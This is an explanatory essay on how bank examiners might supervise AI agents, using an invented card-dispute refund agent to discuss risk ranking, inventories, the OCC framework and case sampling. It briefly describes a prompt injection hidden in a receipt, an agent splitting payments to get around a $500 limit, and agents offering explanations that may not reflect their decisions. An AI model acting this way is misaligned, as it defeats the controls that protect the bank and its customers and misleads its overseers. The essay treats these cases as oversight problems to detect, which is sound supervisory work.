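# How supervisors might examine an AI agent the way they examine a bank

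## What bank examiners do, and what an AI agent changes

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who can demand information and use judgement. It differs from bank regulation, which sets general rules for all banks. Supervisors do much of their work through examinations, which are structured inspections. Officials read a bank's internal documents, question its staff, check some of its transactions and write up their findings. A full examination also ends with a rating.

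Banks have begun to give some of their work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that works through a task over several steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human direction. An agent that can pay out money or reject a complaint does work that examiners have long inspected by looking at people, procedures and fairly simple software.

### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

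Regulation sets rules on matters such as who may own a bank, what business it may do and how much capital it must hold (capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). Supervisors look at how a particular bank manages its risks and make it fix the weaknesses they find. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, link this difference to the kind of information each activity needs. Hard information, such as whether a capital ratio exceeds the minimum, is easy to verify, so rules can be based on it. Soft information, such as the quality of a bank's risk management, takes judgement to assess, and someone has to go into the bank to collect it.

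Examiners have to go into a bank because outsiders cannot see its risks. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, gives the example of an investor who reads that some share of a bank's assets is commercial property loans. The investor cannot tell how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or what the buildings are worth today. Most bad products show their faults fairly soon, but a badly made loan can perform well for years, until a downturn. Risk can also grow quickly, because a bank can move money into a new line of lending much faster than a factory can retool.

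Failures also spread. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the trouble reached banks that resembled it, for instance in having many uninsured deposits or large unrecognised losses on their securities. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed. A bank's owners do not bear the losses its failure causes elsewhere, so they have reason to take more risk than is best for society. Deposit insurance adds to the problem, because insured depositors have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money.

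Rules alone cannot deal with this, partly because nobody can measure the risk they are meant to limit. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but no agency can observe whether a bank has a 1% chance of failing. Regulators therefore set requirements for stand-ins such as capital, and banks adapt to the stand-ins. The first international capital rules required capital against a promise to lend for more than a year but not against a shorter one, so banks wrote a large share of their credit lines for just under a year. The public could not see this happening, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. Regulators later put charges on all committed credit lines, and Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report such lines, so it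 takes someone inside the bank to notice them.

Supervisors also have to deal with whatever banks do with new products before detailed requirements exist, as is now the case with AI agents. Regulators may sensibly want some experience of a product before they write those requirements.

The research that Hirtle and Kovner review suggests that closer supervision lowers a bank's risk with little effect on its profits, while the evidence on whether it reduces lending is mixed. Tarullo is more pessimistic. The three banks that failed in 2023 had mostly complied with the rules, and supervisors exist to catch the problems that remain in such cases. He argues that supervision is prone to these failures even under officials who believe in it. One reason he gives is that agencies try to systematise examiners' work, which discourages the judgement that justifies having examiners. Both accounts can be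 right, and anyone who wants to extend supervision to AI agents should expect it to help on average but still miss some of the most important cases.

### The supervisors

The United States has three federal bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs technology risk. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial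 Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct toward customers and markets.

### The three lines of defence

Examiners do not run the bank, and for the most part they do not repeat its work. They rely on a division of labour inside it that bankers call the three lines of defence. The OCC's *Internal and External Audits* (2016), a handbook for examiners, sets it out as follows:

- The first line is the business itself, the units where risks arise. A lending department that decides whom to lend to is in the first line.
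- The second line is the risk function, which is separate from the business and oversees how the business manages its risks.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance about the policies, people, processes and controls in the other two.

Examiners must then check that the bank's audit programme is adequate, and their conclusion can strongly affect how much else they examine. If the programme looks weak, they examine more. Their review is a further layer on top of the bank's own checks. With a statistical model, for example, the bank's validators assess whether the model is sound. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, internal audit generally does not repeat the validators' work but evaluates whether it is rigorous and effective.

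Part of the reason is that a supervisor who redid the bank's work would become responsible for the bank's mistakes. At the Federal Reserve, the bank must identify and manage its own risks, and the supervisor makes sure that it has strong processes for doing so (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). The FCA follows the same principle in AI Live Testing, a programme for firms putting AI systems into use. The OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* explains that the FCA reviews how a firm tests its system and never tests the system for the firm.

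The other reason is limited staff. The Federal Reserve had about 3,700 professional supervisory staff in 2021, and Tarullo cites press reports from October 2025 of a plan to cut its supervision staff by 30%. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend found that supervisors spend more hours on larger banks, but fewer relative to the banks' size.

Reviewing a bank's own checks is worth little if nobody did the underlying work properly, and a complete file can hide that for a long time. Examiners therefore look at some transactions themselves, and they need to be somewhat suspicious. The OCC (2024) has listed "a nose for b.s." among the qualities of a good supervisor, along with curiosity and fluency with numbers.

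### An invented example: the refund agent

A bank's agent usually involves two companies. The developer trains and supplies the underlying AI model. The deployer, usually the bank, writes the agent's instructions, connects the agent to its own systems and decides what the agent may do.

The refund agent and its numbers are an invented example. The agent belongs to a bank and handles 20,000 disputed card payments a month. It reads customers' messages and may refund up to $500 without approval. It runs on an outside developer's model, which changes about every six weeks.

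Suppose a customer writes that a hotel charged her $180 for a booking she had cancelled. The agent looks up the payment, reads the cancellation email she attached, checks whether the hotel has already returned the money, pays the refund and writes to tell her. For a $700 charge, it would prepare the case and pass it to an employee.

If the agent refunded $500 in every case, it would pay out $10 million in a month. It is more likely to get a small share of cases wrong. At an error rate of 1%, 200 customers a month would be wrongly given or wrongly denied a refund. An examiner who wanted to rule out such errors by redoing all 20,000 cases, at fifteen minutes each, would need 5,000 hours a month, or about thirty people working full time on one agent at one bank.

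So the examiner turns to the three lines of defense. The disputes department owns the agent and answers for what it does. The risk function should have challenged the $500 limit and the tests behind it before the agent went live, and should now be monitoring the results. Internal audit should have checked that the risk function actually made that challenge. The first soft information an examiner should seek is probably whether anyone in these three groups understands the agent well enough.

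### What sets an agent apart from a bank's other models

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and supervisors have an established way of examining these models. An AI agent differs from them in four ways that affect almost every tool examiners use.

An AI agent acts as well as estimates. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and then a loan officer or another program decides what to do with that estimate. The refund agent pays the money itself, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy. The OCC (2026), in a framework for its own examiners, points out that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Limits on authority help, but like capital rules they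 are proxies, and an agent can comply with them while defeating their purpose. For example, an agent with a $500 limit on each payment could settle a $900 dispute with two payments of $450. JPMorgan Chase has told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that its own plans for governing agents include narrow access rights, traceable actions and "circuit breakers".

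An AI agent can produce different results from the same input. A language model normally produces text by drawing each next fragment of a word from a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same dispute can diverge early and end with a refund in one and a refusal in the other. Ten steps with two options at each make 1,024 possible routes through a single case. The OECD reports this as one of the two main difficulties to come out of AI Live Testing so far. Firms cannot test every relevant route before deploying an agent, and the usual fallback, a human in control, is a limited way to verify everything the agent might do. One correct rerun of a case therefore proves rather little to an examiner.

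A bank that builds its own credit model decides when to rebuild it, but the refund agent's model changes eight or nine times a year on the developer's schedule. Each version handles nearly 28,000 cases before it is replaced. Supervisors generally assign ratings once a year. By the time an examiner reads last year's test results, the model that produced them may be several versions out of date, and the bank may not know what the developer changed. The OCC's framework partly allows for this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the scope and frequency of a bank's checks may depend on how fast a system changes and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models.

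Outsiders can influence an AI agent through what it reads. A loan applicant who lies about their salary changes one input to a credit model, but the calculation stays the same. A message to a bank's refund agent can contain an instruction, and if the agent follows it, the customer has changed the procedure itself. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with small print saying that the bank has already approved the claim and that the agent should pay without further checks. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harm it can do depends on what the agent can access, which is why the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker can exploit.

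### Examining the bank or examining the developer

People who propose bank-style supervision for AI may mean examining a bank's use of an agent or examining the company that made the model. For the refund agent, an examiner at the bank would ask why the limit is $500, who reads the complaints and what the bank does when the model changes. An examiner at the model's developer would ask how the developer trained the model, what its tests found and who can alter the model after release.

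In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervising developers as banks are supervised, by officials with strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents and observe meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that many of its most serious risks are still speculative, so a government should start by gathering information and have the power to act later.

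He concedes that officials may grow too deferential to an industry that knows more and pays far better, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that their access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, and he thinks frontier AI meets that test.

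Whether Wills is right about that makes little difference to the refund agent's bank, because the bank already has a supervisor whose powers cover its use of software as well as its lending. Wills is also worried about a different problem, harm to society at large, such as help with building weapons. A model could be harmless in that respect and still be very bad at handling card disputes. The two inquiries overlap in the evidence they need, since only the developer can supply some of what the bank's examiner needs to know.

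### The present US position

In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) with a new version (SR 26-2), which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. On November 4 the OCC published its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence*, named after the term the US administration has officially used for all AI since that autumn. The framework sets no requirements for banks. However, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks usually comply closely with guidance of this kind.

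## Deciding which agents to examine and how closely

Supervisors cannot examine everything, because examinations take too much work. According to a July essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, teams of up to a dozen people can spend six to twelve weeks on one examination. That is at most 144 weeks of work, or about three years for one person. A large bank could have hundreds of agents, so an examiner has to choose which few to examine this closely.

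Risk-based supervision is the usual way to decide. The bank lists what it has and ranks each item by the harm it could do, and the highest-ranked items get the most scrutiny. An examiner can plan from the list and ranking, but only after checking that both are believable. The bank has some reason to rank an agent low, since a low rank means fewer tests and approvals, so an examiner has reason to re-rank a few of the agents at the bottom.

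US supervisors have recently come to rely more on ranking. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025), a bulletin on community banks, dropped mandatory examination activities that no statute or regulation requires, starting in January 2026. Examiners now focus more on material financial risks. An agent that wrongly refuses small refunds may harm thousands of customers without ever becoming a material financial risk to its bank, so whether supervisors examine it may depend on what they rank by.

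### The inventory

A bank needs to know which agents it has before it can rank them. Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The US agencies' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the models' risks both individually and together.

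An agent needs a fuller entry than a credit model does, because the bank has to record what the agent may do as well as what it calculates. The OCC's framework for examiners, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, covers what an agent is for and not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. The inventory may link these boundaries to the agent's owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and backup arrangements. The entry for the invented refund agent might read as follows:

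- The head of the disputes department owns the agent.
- It handles disputed card payments, but not loan complaints or suspected identity theft.
- A customer's message starts it. No other agent may do so.
- It can read payment records and customers' attachments, and it can pay refunds of up to $500.
- It passes larger disputes to an employee.
- It runs on a named version of an outside developer's model. If the model is unavailable, staff take over.

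The owner's name should be more than a formality. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks can say whose name belongs on the examination finding.

### How SR 26-2 ranks a model

The agencies left agents out of SR 26-2, but banks already rank their other models in roughly this way, and many will probably start from it when they rank agents. As a procedure, it has six steps:

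1. Assess the model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
2. Measure its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can often put a number on this, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.
3. Judge its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does not.
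4. Combine exposure and purpose to get the model's materiality.
5. Consider the inherent risk in light of the materiality, and check how people actually use the model. A sound model can still be very risky if the bank misapplies it.
6. Set the level of oversight. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model of high materiality calls for more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

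The agencies give no formula for combining these judgements. Suppose a bank uses a complicated model to predict how many people will visit its branches, and a simple one to estimate losses on $5 billion of mortgages. The branch model has more inherent risk, but the mortgage model is far more material and should normally get more oversight. The same model can also rank differently at two banks that use it for different things.

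The refund agent would rate fairly high. It is complex, and its inputs include text written by strangers. Large sums depend on it, and it does work in which the bank has legal duties to its customers. However, the method was made for models that estimate and do not act. Two agents might run on the same model and handle the same disputes, but one pays refunds while the other only recommends them. Their inherent risk, exposure and purpose would look much alike. A careful bank would rate them differently when it considered their use, but SR 26-2 gives little guidance on how much the ratings should differ.

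SR 26-2 also leaves out simple software that follows fixed rules, which it does not count as a model. A program that pays every dispute under $500 would therefore not appear in a ranking of models, although it could lose as much money as the refund agent.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, its framework for examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. It covers ordinary banking uses of AI, such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It matters mostly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC prepared the text with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

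The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the agency does not expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and soundly and to obey the law, whatever technology they use. It plans to update the framework regularly as the technology changes and interested parties give feedback. Examiners should fit their work at a community bank to the bank's size, complexity and risks.

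The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each come under two of them.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
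| Control | What may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; management of data; management of model risk; human approval and monitoring |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human approval and monitoring; tracking of performance; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures while its critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
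| Assurance | The evidence that controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Most of the components are long-standing subjects of bank examination. The larger departure from SR 26-2 is in how a bank may rank its agents. The OCC suggests ranking them by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much of the decision the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. This brings the crude refund program back into consideration, since it has the same authority to pay as the refund agent.

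Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider: the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, the system's origin, the scope of its permissions, and its dependence on other systems. The bank may assess these factors before it deploys an agent and again after a material change.

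Human oversight comes in two forms. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If the refund agent works around the clock, it handles about 28 disputes an hour, or roughly one every two minutes. An employee watching it could not read every message and attachment in that time, so her practical ability to step in would depend on automatic alerts that flag which cases to stop.

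Another advantage of ranking agents by consequence is that the rank can stay valid when the model changes. The refund agent's model changes about every six weeks, but a new version does not change the $500 limit or the number of disputes. The bank's test results may go out of date while its ranking stays roughly right. The bank should still review the ranking if a new version can do something the old one could not, such as operate a website the bank had assumed the agent could not use.

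The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers and illustrative definitions of those tiers. Neither is binding, and a bank may use different tiers. The OCC states even the main principle tentatively, writing that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure or misuse. This leaves room for judgement, but it also means that two examiners could reasonably place the same agent in different tiers, and a bank that disagreed with both would have no text to settle the matter.

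Canada's approach is different. Its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has a model risk guideline, E-23, that takes effect in May 2027. OSFI counts AI methods as models, so a Canadian bank would probably list the refund agent in the same inventory as its credit models. The bank would then rate the agent's risk using both quantitative and qualitative factors, and the rating would determine how intensively the bank managed it. A single scale makes it easier to compare an agent with everything else the validators must find time to review. The American arrangement is looser, but it better suits an agent whose danger comes mainly from its permissions.

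### Ranking the refund agent

The refund agent can pay out at most $10 million a month (20,000 payments of $500) without an employee's approval. The likely loss is much smaller. If the agent got 1% of cases wrong, and every error were an unnecessary $500 refund, the bank would lose $100,000 a month.

The larger figure is better for ranking because the agent's errors may not stay scattered. If a customer finds wording that makes the agent pay and posts it online, the agent may be wrong in nearly every case where someone copies it. The agent's past error rate would not predict this.

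The total could exceed even $10 million, because that figure is based on one payment per dispute and the usual number of disputes. The agent might be able to split a claim into several payments, and a trick that works would attract more disputes. A cap on the agent's total payments would be a firmer limit. A cap of $150,000 a day, for example, would limit payments to $4.5 million in a 30-day month, however many disputes came in.

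Suppose the bank uses three tiers, which are as invented as the agent. The high tier is for agents that can do serious harm to the bank or its customers before a person steps in. The middle tier is for agents that act alone but make only small, correctable mistakes, and for agents whose most costly actions need approval. The low tier is for agents that only prepare work for staff. The refund agent's tier then depends on how the bank sets it up:

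| Set-up | Most that can leave without approval in a month | What the agent decides alone | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 limit | $10 million | Disputes up to $500 | High |
| $50 limit | $1 million | Disputes up to $50 | Middle |
| An employee approves each refund | $0 | Refusals | Middle |
| An employee approves each refund and each refusal | $0 | Nothing | Low |

Lowering the limit to $50 cuts the bank's maximum loss by 90%. It also protects customers, because employees decide the larger claims, such as the hotel guest's disputed $180 charge. But it gives staff more work. If half of all disputes were for more than $50, employees would have to decide 10,000 cases a month, which would take 2,500 hours at fifteen minutes each.

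Requiring approval for each refund removes the risk of unapproved payments but leaves the agent free to refuse valid claims. A refusal creates no transaction for anyone to check, and the customer may give up. It would therefore be a mistake for an examiner to rank agents only by the money that could leave the bank, because that would put this version of the agent at the bottom.

Approval also lowers the risk only if employees actually review the cases. Suppose one employee works 150 hours a month and approves all 20,000 decisions. She has 27 seconds for each, which is barely enough time to open the attachments. An examiner can work this out from the staff rota before looking at any cases, and should then put the agent back in the high tier.

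### Agents that the inventory misses

So far the bank has known about its agent and described it correctly, but a real bank might do neither. The American Banker article asks whether banks' inventories cover browser extensions, employees' personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. These can easily affect how a registered agent should be ranked. Suppose the employee who approves disputes over $500 starts pasting them into a consumer chatbot and following its advice. The inventory still shows a human deciding every large claim, but the employee is now mostly passing on answers from a second AI system that nobody at the bank has tested.

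An examiner can look for such tools by comparing the inventory with records kept for other reasons, such as expense claims, payments to AI suppliers, network traffic and the list of programs that hold login credentials. Reading the inventory more carefully will not reveal them. If a quick search turns up five agents that the bank did not know about, the examiner should doubt the rest of the inventory.

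Some agents can start other agents, which may exist for only a few minutes. The refund agent might start one helper to read a long email chain and another to check a hotel's cancellation policy. Most helpers would be gone before anyone could rank them, so instead of registering each one, the bank can register the agent that starts them, along with what it may start and which permissions it may pass on. That agent's tier should then reflect everything the group can do.

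Ranking each agent alone also hides how errors build up between them. American Banker points out that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and validator, whereas agents work as networks in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose five agents handle each dispute in turn and each is right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent and none corrects another's, all five are right in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of cases. Nearly 1,000 of the 20,000 disputes each month would then contain an error. The bank should therefore rank the whole process of settling a dispute as well as the agents within it.

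Permissions are a problem when they go beyond the agent's stated purpose. The refund agent's entry in the inventory might mention only refunds, while the account it uses can also change customers' addresses and raise their credit limits, perhaps because an engineer copied the settings from an older program. A customer's hidden instruction could then do far more than obtain an undeserved $500. Someone ranking the agent by its purpose would miss this. The examiner should ask for the access settings and rank the agent by the most harmful action they allow. If the bank thinks the tier is too high, it can remove the permissions that raised it.

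### Customers' own agents

An inventory lists the agents a bank has deployed, but customers can have agents too. A customer might tell a personal AI assistant to check her card statement every month and dispute anything that looks wrong. Under the operational resilience part of the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank's arrangements may address outside agents that interact through its channels.

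The most obvious effect would be more disputes. Many people do not bother to dispute an $18 charge, because writing to the bank takes more time than the money is worth to them. An assistant saves them that time. If disputes tripled to 60,000 a month, the most that the refund agent could pay without approval would rise from $10 million to $30 million, even though the bank had changed nothing. Many of the new claims might be valid.

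A dishonest customer's agent could also probe the bank's agent for weaknesses by sending many versions of the same claim and reusing the wording that works best. People can do this by hand, but unlike an agent, they get tired. The bank may also be unable to tell whether the customer approved a claim or even knows that her agent made it.

The bank can assign a tier to the channel that customers' agents use, since it cannot assign one to each agent and the examiner has no obvious way to inspect them. It can ask what would happen to its dispute process if ten times as many messages arrived, most of them from software, and it can limit how many claims one account may submit in a day. But it should not assume that every automated claim is an attack. A customer who uses an assistant because she is ill or finds forms difficult has the same right to a correct decision as anyone else.

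### Low-ranked agents that fail together

A bank might have forty minor agents, each with a task such as waiving small fees, summarising complaints or booking appointments. Each belongs in the low or middle tier. But if they all run on the same model, a fault in a new version can affect all of them on the same day.

Suppose each of the bank's forty agents has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any month. The bank should then expect an average of 0.8 faulty agents a month, whether or not the faults are connected. If the faults are independent, they will nearly always come one or two at a time, and staff can deal with them. If every fault comes from the shared model, no agent fails in 98% of months and all forty fail at once in the other 2%. A ranking that considers one agent at a time gives the same result in both cases.

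The bank's backup plans can make this worse. Each of the forty plans may rely on employees taking over and be realistic by itself, but several could depend on the same thirty employees. An examiner who reads the plans one by one will miss the problem, but could find it in an afternoon by adding up the staff they require.

In SR 26-2, the US agencies address this kind of problem by treating it as sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and to consider shared data, assumptions and methods that could affect several models at once. But SR 26-2 excludes agents. In the framework that does cover them, the OCC notes that AI risk can affect several categories of risk, but adds that it does not imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The framework for agents therefore lacks the advice to aggregate risks, though banks may still do so. Morrison Foerster's summary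 includes "concentrations" among the things a bank's internal reports might cover.

Harm can also come from many agents that are all working correctly. In a hypothetical case, an airline cancels hundreds of flights, and refund agents at twenty banks each approve their customers' valid claims within minutes. The banks recover the money from the airline through the card networks. If employees had handled the claims, the demands might have reached the airline over several weeks, giving it time to arrange a loan. Instead they arrive in two days, and the airline runs out of cash and cancels its remaining flights, which leads to more claims. Card companies can lessen the impact, for instance by holding back some of a merchant's money in advance. But no bank would discover the problem by ranking its own agent, because no agent made a mistake, so only someone who can see several banks at once, such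 as their supervisor, could notice it.

### Whether AI should be its own risk category

Banks sort their risks into categories such as credit, operational and compliance risk. In the OCC's view, AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks in these categories, and banks should manage its effects there. The agency tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category, and it does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a bank's board is willing to accept) for AI.

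This has a lot to recommend it. If the bank refuses a valid claim, the customer loses the same amount whether an agent or an employee made the decision, and the bank has the same legal duties. Compliance staff know those duties best, while a separate AI department might know more about models but less about disputes. A separate category would also group the refund agent with a tool that corrects spelling in internal memos, because both contain a language model, and leave out the crude program that pays claims by a fixed rule. That is close to ranking by technology, which the OCC is rightly trying to avoid.

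The case for a separate category starts from the danger of overly broad labels. In a September essay, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of AAA, the highest credit rating. In the early 2000s, markets and regulators treated everything with that rating as similarly safe, whether it was a company's bond or a security assembled from the riskier parts of other securities. Small classification errors like this can persist and grow until they threaten the financial system. "Operational risk" could hide differences in the same way, since it covers both a computer that stops working and an agent that keeps working but follows a fraudster's instructions. The computer failure is obvious within minutes, while the fraud may look like a month of unusually high activity.

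But a single category for AI would be too broad as well, so the AAA example is an argument for finer distinctions, wherever the bank puts them. The better argument for a separate category is that it would make someone responsible for adding up the risk across departments. If forty agents are spread across twelve departments, each department head can truthfully report that the risk is small, and nobody has the job of noticing that the agents share a model.

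The OCC seems right to keep AI inside the existing categories, but too relaxed about aggregation. A bank can fix most of this within them by recording the underlying model and version of every agent in its inventory, and making one person responsible for identifying the affected agents whenever the developer announces a change. The examiner can then ask that person which agents would stop working, or start making the same mistake, if the new version were faulty.

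## How an examination runs, from document request to case sampling

Once supervisors have chosen an agent to examine closely, they can proceed in much the same order as they would when examining a lending department. They plan the work, request documents, interview staff, follow a process from start to finish, check a sample of cases, discuss their conclusions with management and write a report. Supervisors can adapt all of these steps to the invented refund agent, and some work better on software than on people.

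### The right to see the bank's records

A bank must let its examiners in. US federal law allows the OCC's examiners to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents (people who act for the bank) under oath. Other statutes give the Federal Reserve and the FDIC similar powers. Examiners need neither a court order nor a suspicion of wrongdoing. In the euro area, the European Central Bank may demand information, examine a bank's books and inspect its premises. British supervisors can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert.

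These powers extend to a bank's use of AI. Officials from four federal agencies told a symposium that they already had the statutory authority to regulate it, according to the ABA Banking Journal. They added that a bank is responsible for how it uses AI even if another company supplies it. The refund agent's instructions, permissions and traces (the stored records of what it read and did) are bank records like any others. It is much harder for a bank examiner to get the developer's records of how it trained the model, which are not bank records.

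### Why the findings stay confidential

Examiners' conclusions about a bank are confidential supervisory information. The examination report belongs to the agency, even though the bank has a copy. The bank may show it to its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, but generally not to investors, customers or journalists. It cannot advertise even a favourable rating.

Confidentiality makes it less risky for a bank to be candid. A bank that publicly announced that its lending files were in disorder might lose depositors and attract lawsuits, while telling an examiner would probably lead to an order to fix them. Congress removed another deterrent by letting a bank show its supervisor a lawyer's advice without losing the right to withhold it from others.

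Candour could matter even more for the refund agent. One of the most useful documents an examiner could read is a list of the messages that have tricked the agent into paying. Fraudsters could use the same list, so a bank that expected it to leak would have good reason never to write it.

Because examination reports are confidential, banks learn little from each other's examinations. Examiners might find the same weakness at twenty banks that use the same model, and no bank could read the other nineteen reports. Each bank can still tell the developer about the weakness, because its own business records do not become secret when an examiner reads them. But only the supervisors would know how common the weakness was, so any general warning would have to come from them.

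### Planning and the request letter

The examiner in charge first decides what to cover, over what period and with which staff. Newsroom America reports that the OCC has instructed its examiners to tailor their work on AI to how material each use is. For an agent, the plan also has to name the versions to examine. A review of the past year would cover eight or nine versions of the refund agent's model, which is too many to study closely. The examiner might choose the current version, the one before it and any version that was in use when complaints rose.

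Some weeks before the main work begins, the examiners send a request letter. If people handled the disputes, the letter would ask for the procedures manual, complaint figures, training records and recent audit reports. For the refund agent it should also ask for:

- the agent's written instructions, with every change and the name of whoever approved it;
- the permissions of the account the agent uses, exported directly from the bank's systems;
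- the name and dates of each model version, and the tests the bank ran before using it;
- a complete list of the period's disputes, including refusals;
- a log of every time an employee overruled or stopped the agent.

The export matters because a manager's description of the permissions may be out of date. The full list of disputes lets the examiners, rather than the bank, choose the cases later.

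The letter should also require the bank to preserve everything it can, because the model will usually change once or twice during an examination of six to twelve weeks. The bank can keep the old instructions, settings and traces, but not a model that runs on the developer's computers. If the developer withdraws a version halfway through, the examiners will have records of what it did but will be unable to run new tests on it.

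### Interviews and the walk-through

Examiners interview staff partly to find out whether they understand the documents the bank has sent. It helps to ask several people the same question separately, such as who can raise the $500 limit. If the head of disputes, the risk officer and the engineer give three different answers, the bank has a weakness regardless of its written policy.

An examiner could also ask the agent why it refused a claim, though the answer would be at best a hint about what to test. It would probably be fluent and sensible, but a language model produces such an answer the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the answer describes what led to the refusal. The agent might give another reason if asked again, and the model answering may not be the version that made the decision. People also invent reasons after the fact, but an employee usually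 remembers something of the case and can face consequences for lying to an examiner.

In a walk-through, the examiner follows one case from beginning to end and compares what happens with the written procedure. For the hotel guest's $180 claim, the examiner would trace the agent's work from the guest's first message to the agent's reply, and at each step could ask what would happen if something were missing or late. For example, the examiner could ask whether the guest would get $180 twice if the hotel's own refund arrived a day after the agent checked for one, and whether anyone would notice.

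An employee is likely to be more careful than usual when an examiner sits beside her. Software is easier to inspect in this respect, because the examiner can watch the refund agent through a read-only copy of its activity, which leaves no sign in anything the agent reads.

### Drawing a sample of cases

An examiner can learn from documents and interviews how the bank means to handle disputes, but has to read cases to learn how it actually handles them. For the refund agent, this means reading traces, much as a loan examiner chooses some loan files and checks whether the borrower's income, the valuation and the approval are all there and make sense.

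The examiner should start by checking that the list of cases is complete. If the bank's payment ledger shows 14,200 refunds in a month but only 14,050 have a trace, the examiner should review the other 150 first, because someone or something paid out money without leaving the usual record. Refusals do not appear in the ledger, so the examiner would check them against customers' messages.

A sample might then have two parts. For one, the examiner chooses cases where trouble seems likely: refunds just under $500, several payments to one customer, refusals that led to a complaint, and decisions from the first days after a model change. The other is random, because the examiner may be wrong about where the trouble is. Reviewing a hundred traces at fifteen minutes each would take 25 hours, which one examiner could manage in a week. How much the examiner can conclude from a hundred cases depends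 on how rare the errors are.

People who decide disputes by hand often record the result and a line or two of explanation. An agent can log every document it opened and every action it took, with the time of each. If the agent never opened the customer's cancellation email, an examiner should be able to see that in the log, but might never find out if a human employee had missed the same email.

### Running the examiner's own cases

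Examiners can also test the agent on made-up cases. The bank connects a copy of the agent, with the same instructions and model version, to a simulated payment system that moves no money. The examiner then submits disputes and sees how the copy handles them.

The best test cases are real disputes with one detail changed. Suppose the examiner takes the $180 hotel claim, moves the date of the cancellation email to after the hotel's deadline, and leaves everything else the same. If the agent should now refuse the claim and does so in all 20 runs, it is probably using the date. If it still pays in 9 of them, it may be relying on something else, such as how upset the customer sounds. An examiner couldn't run this test on a loan officer, who would remember the file from one run to the next.

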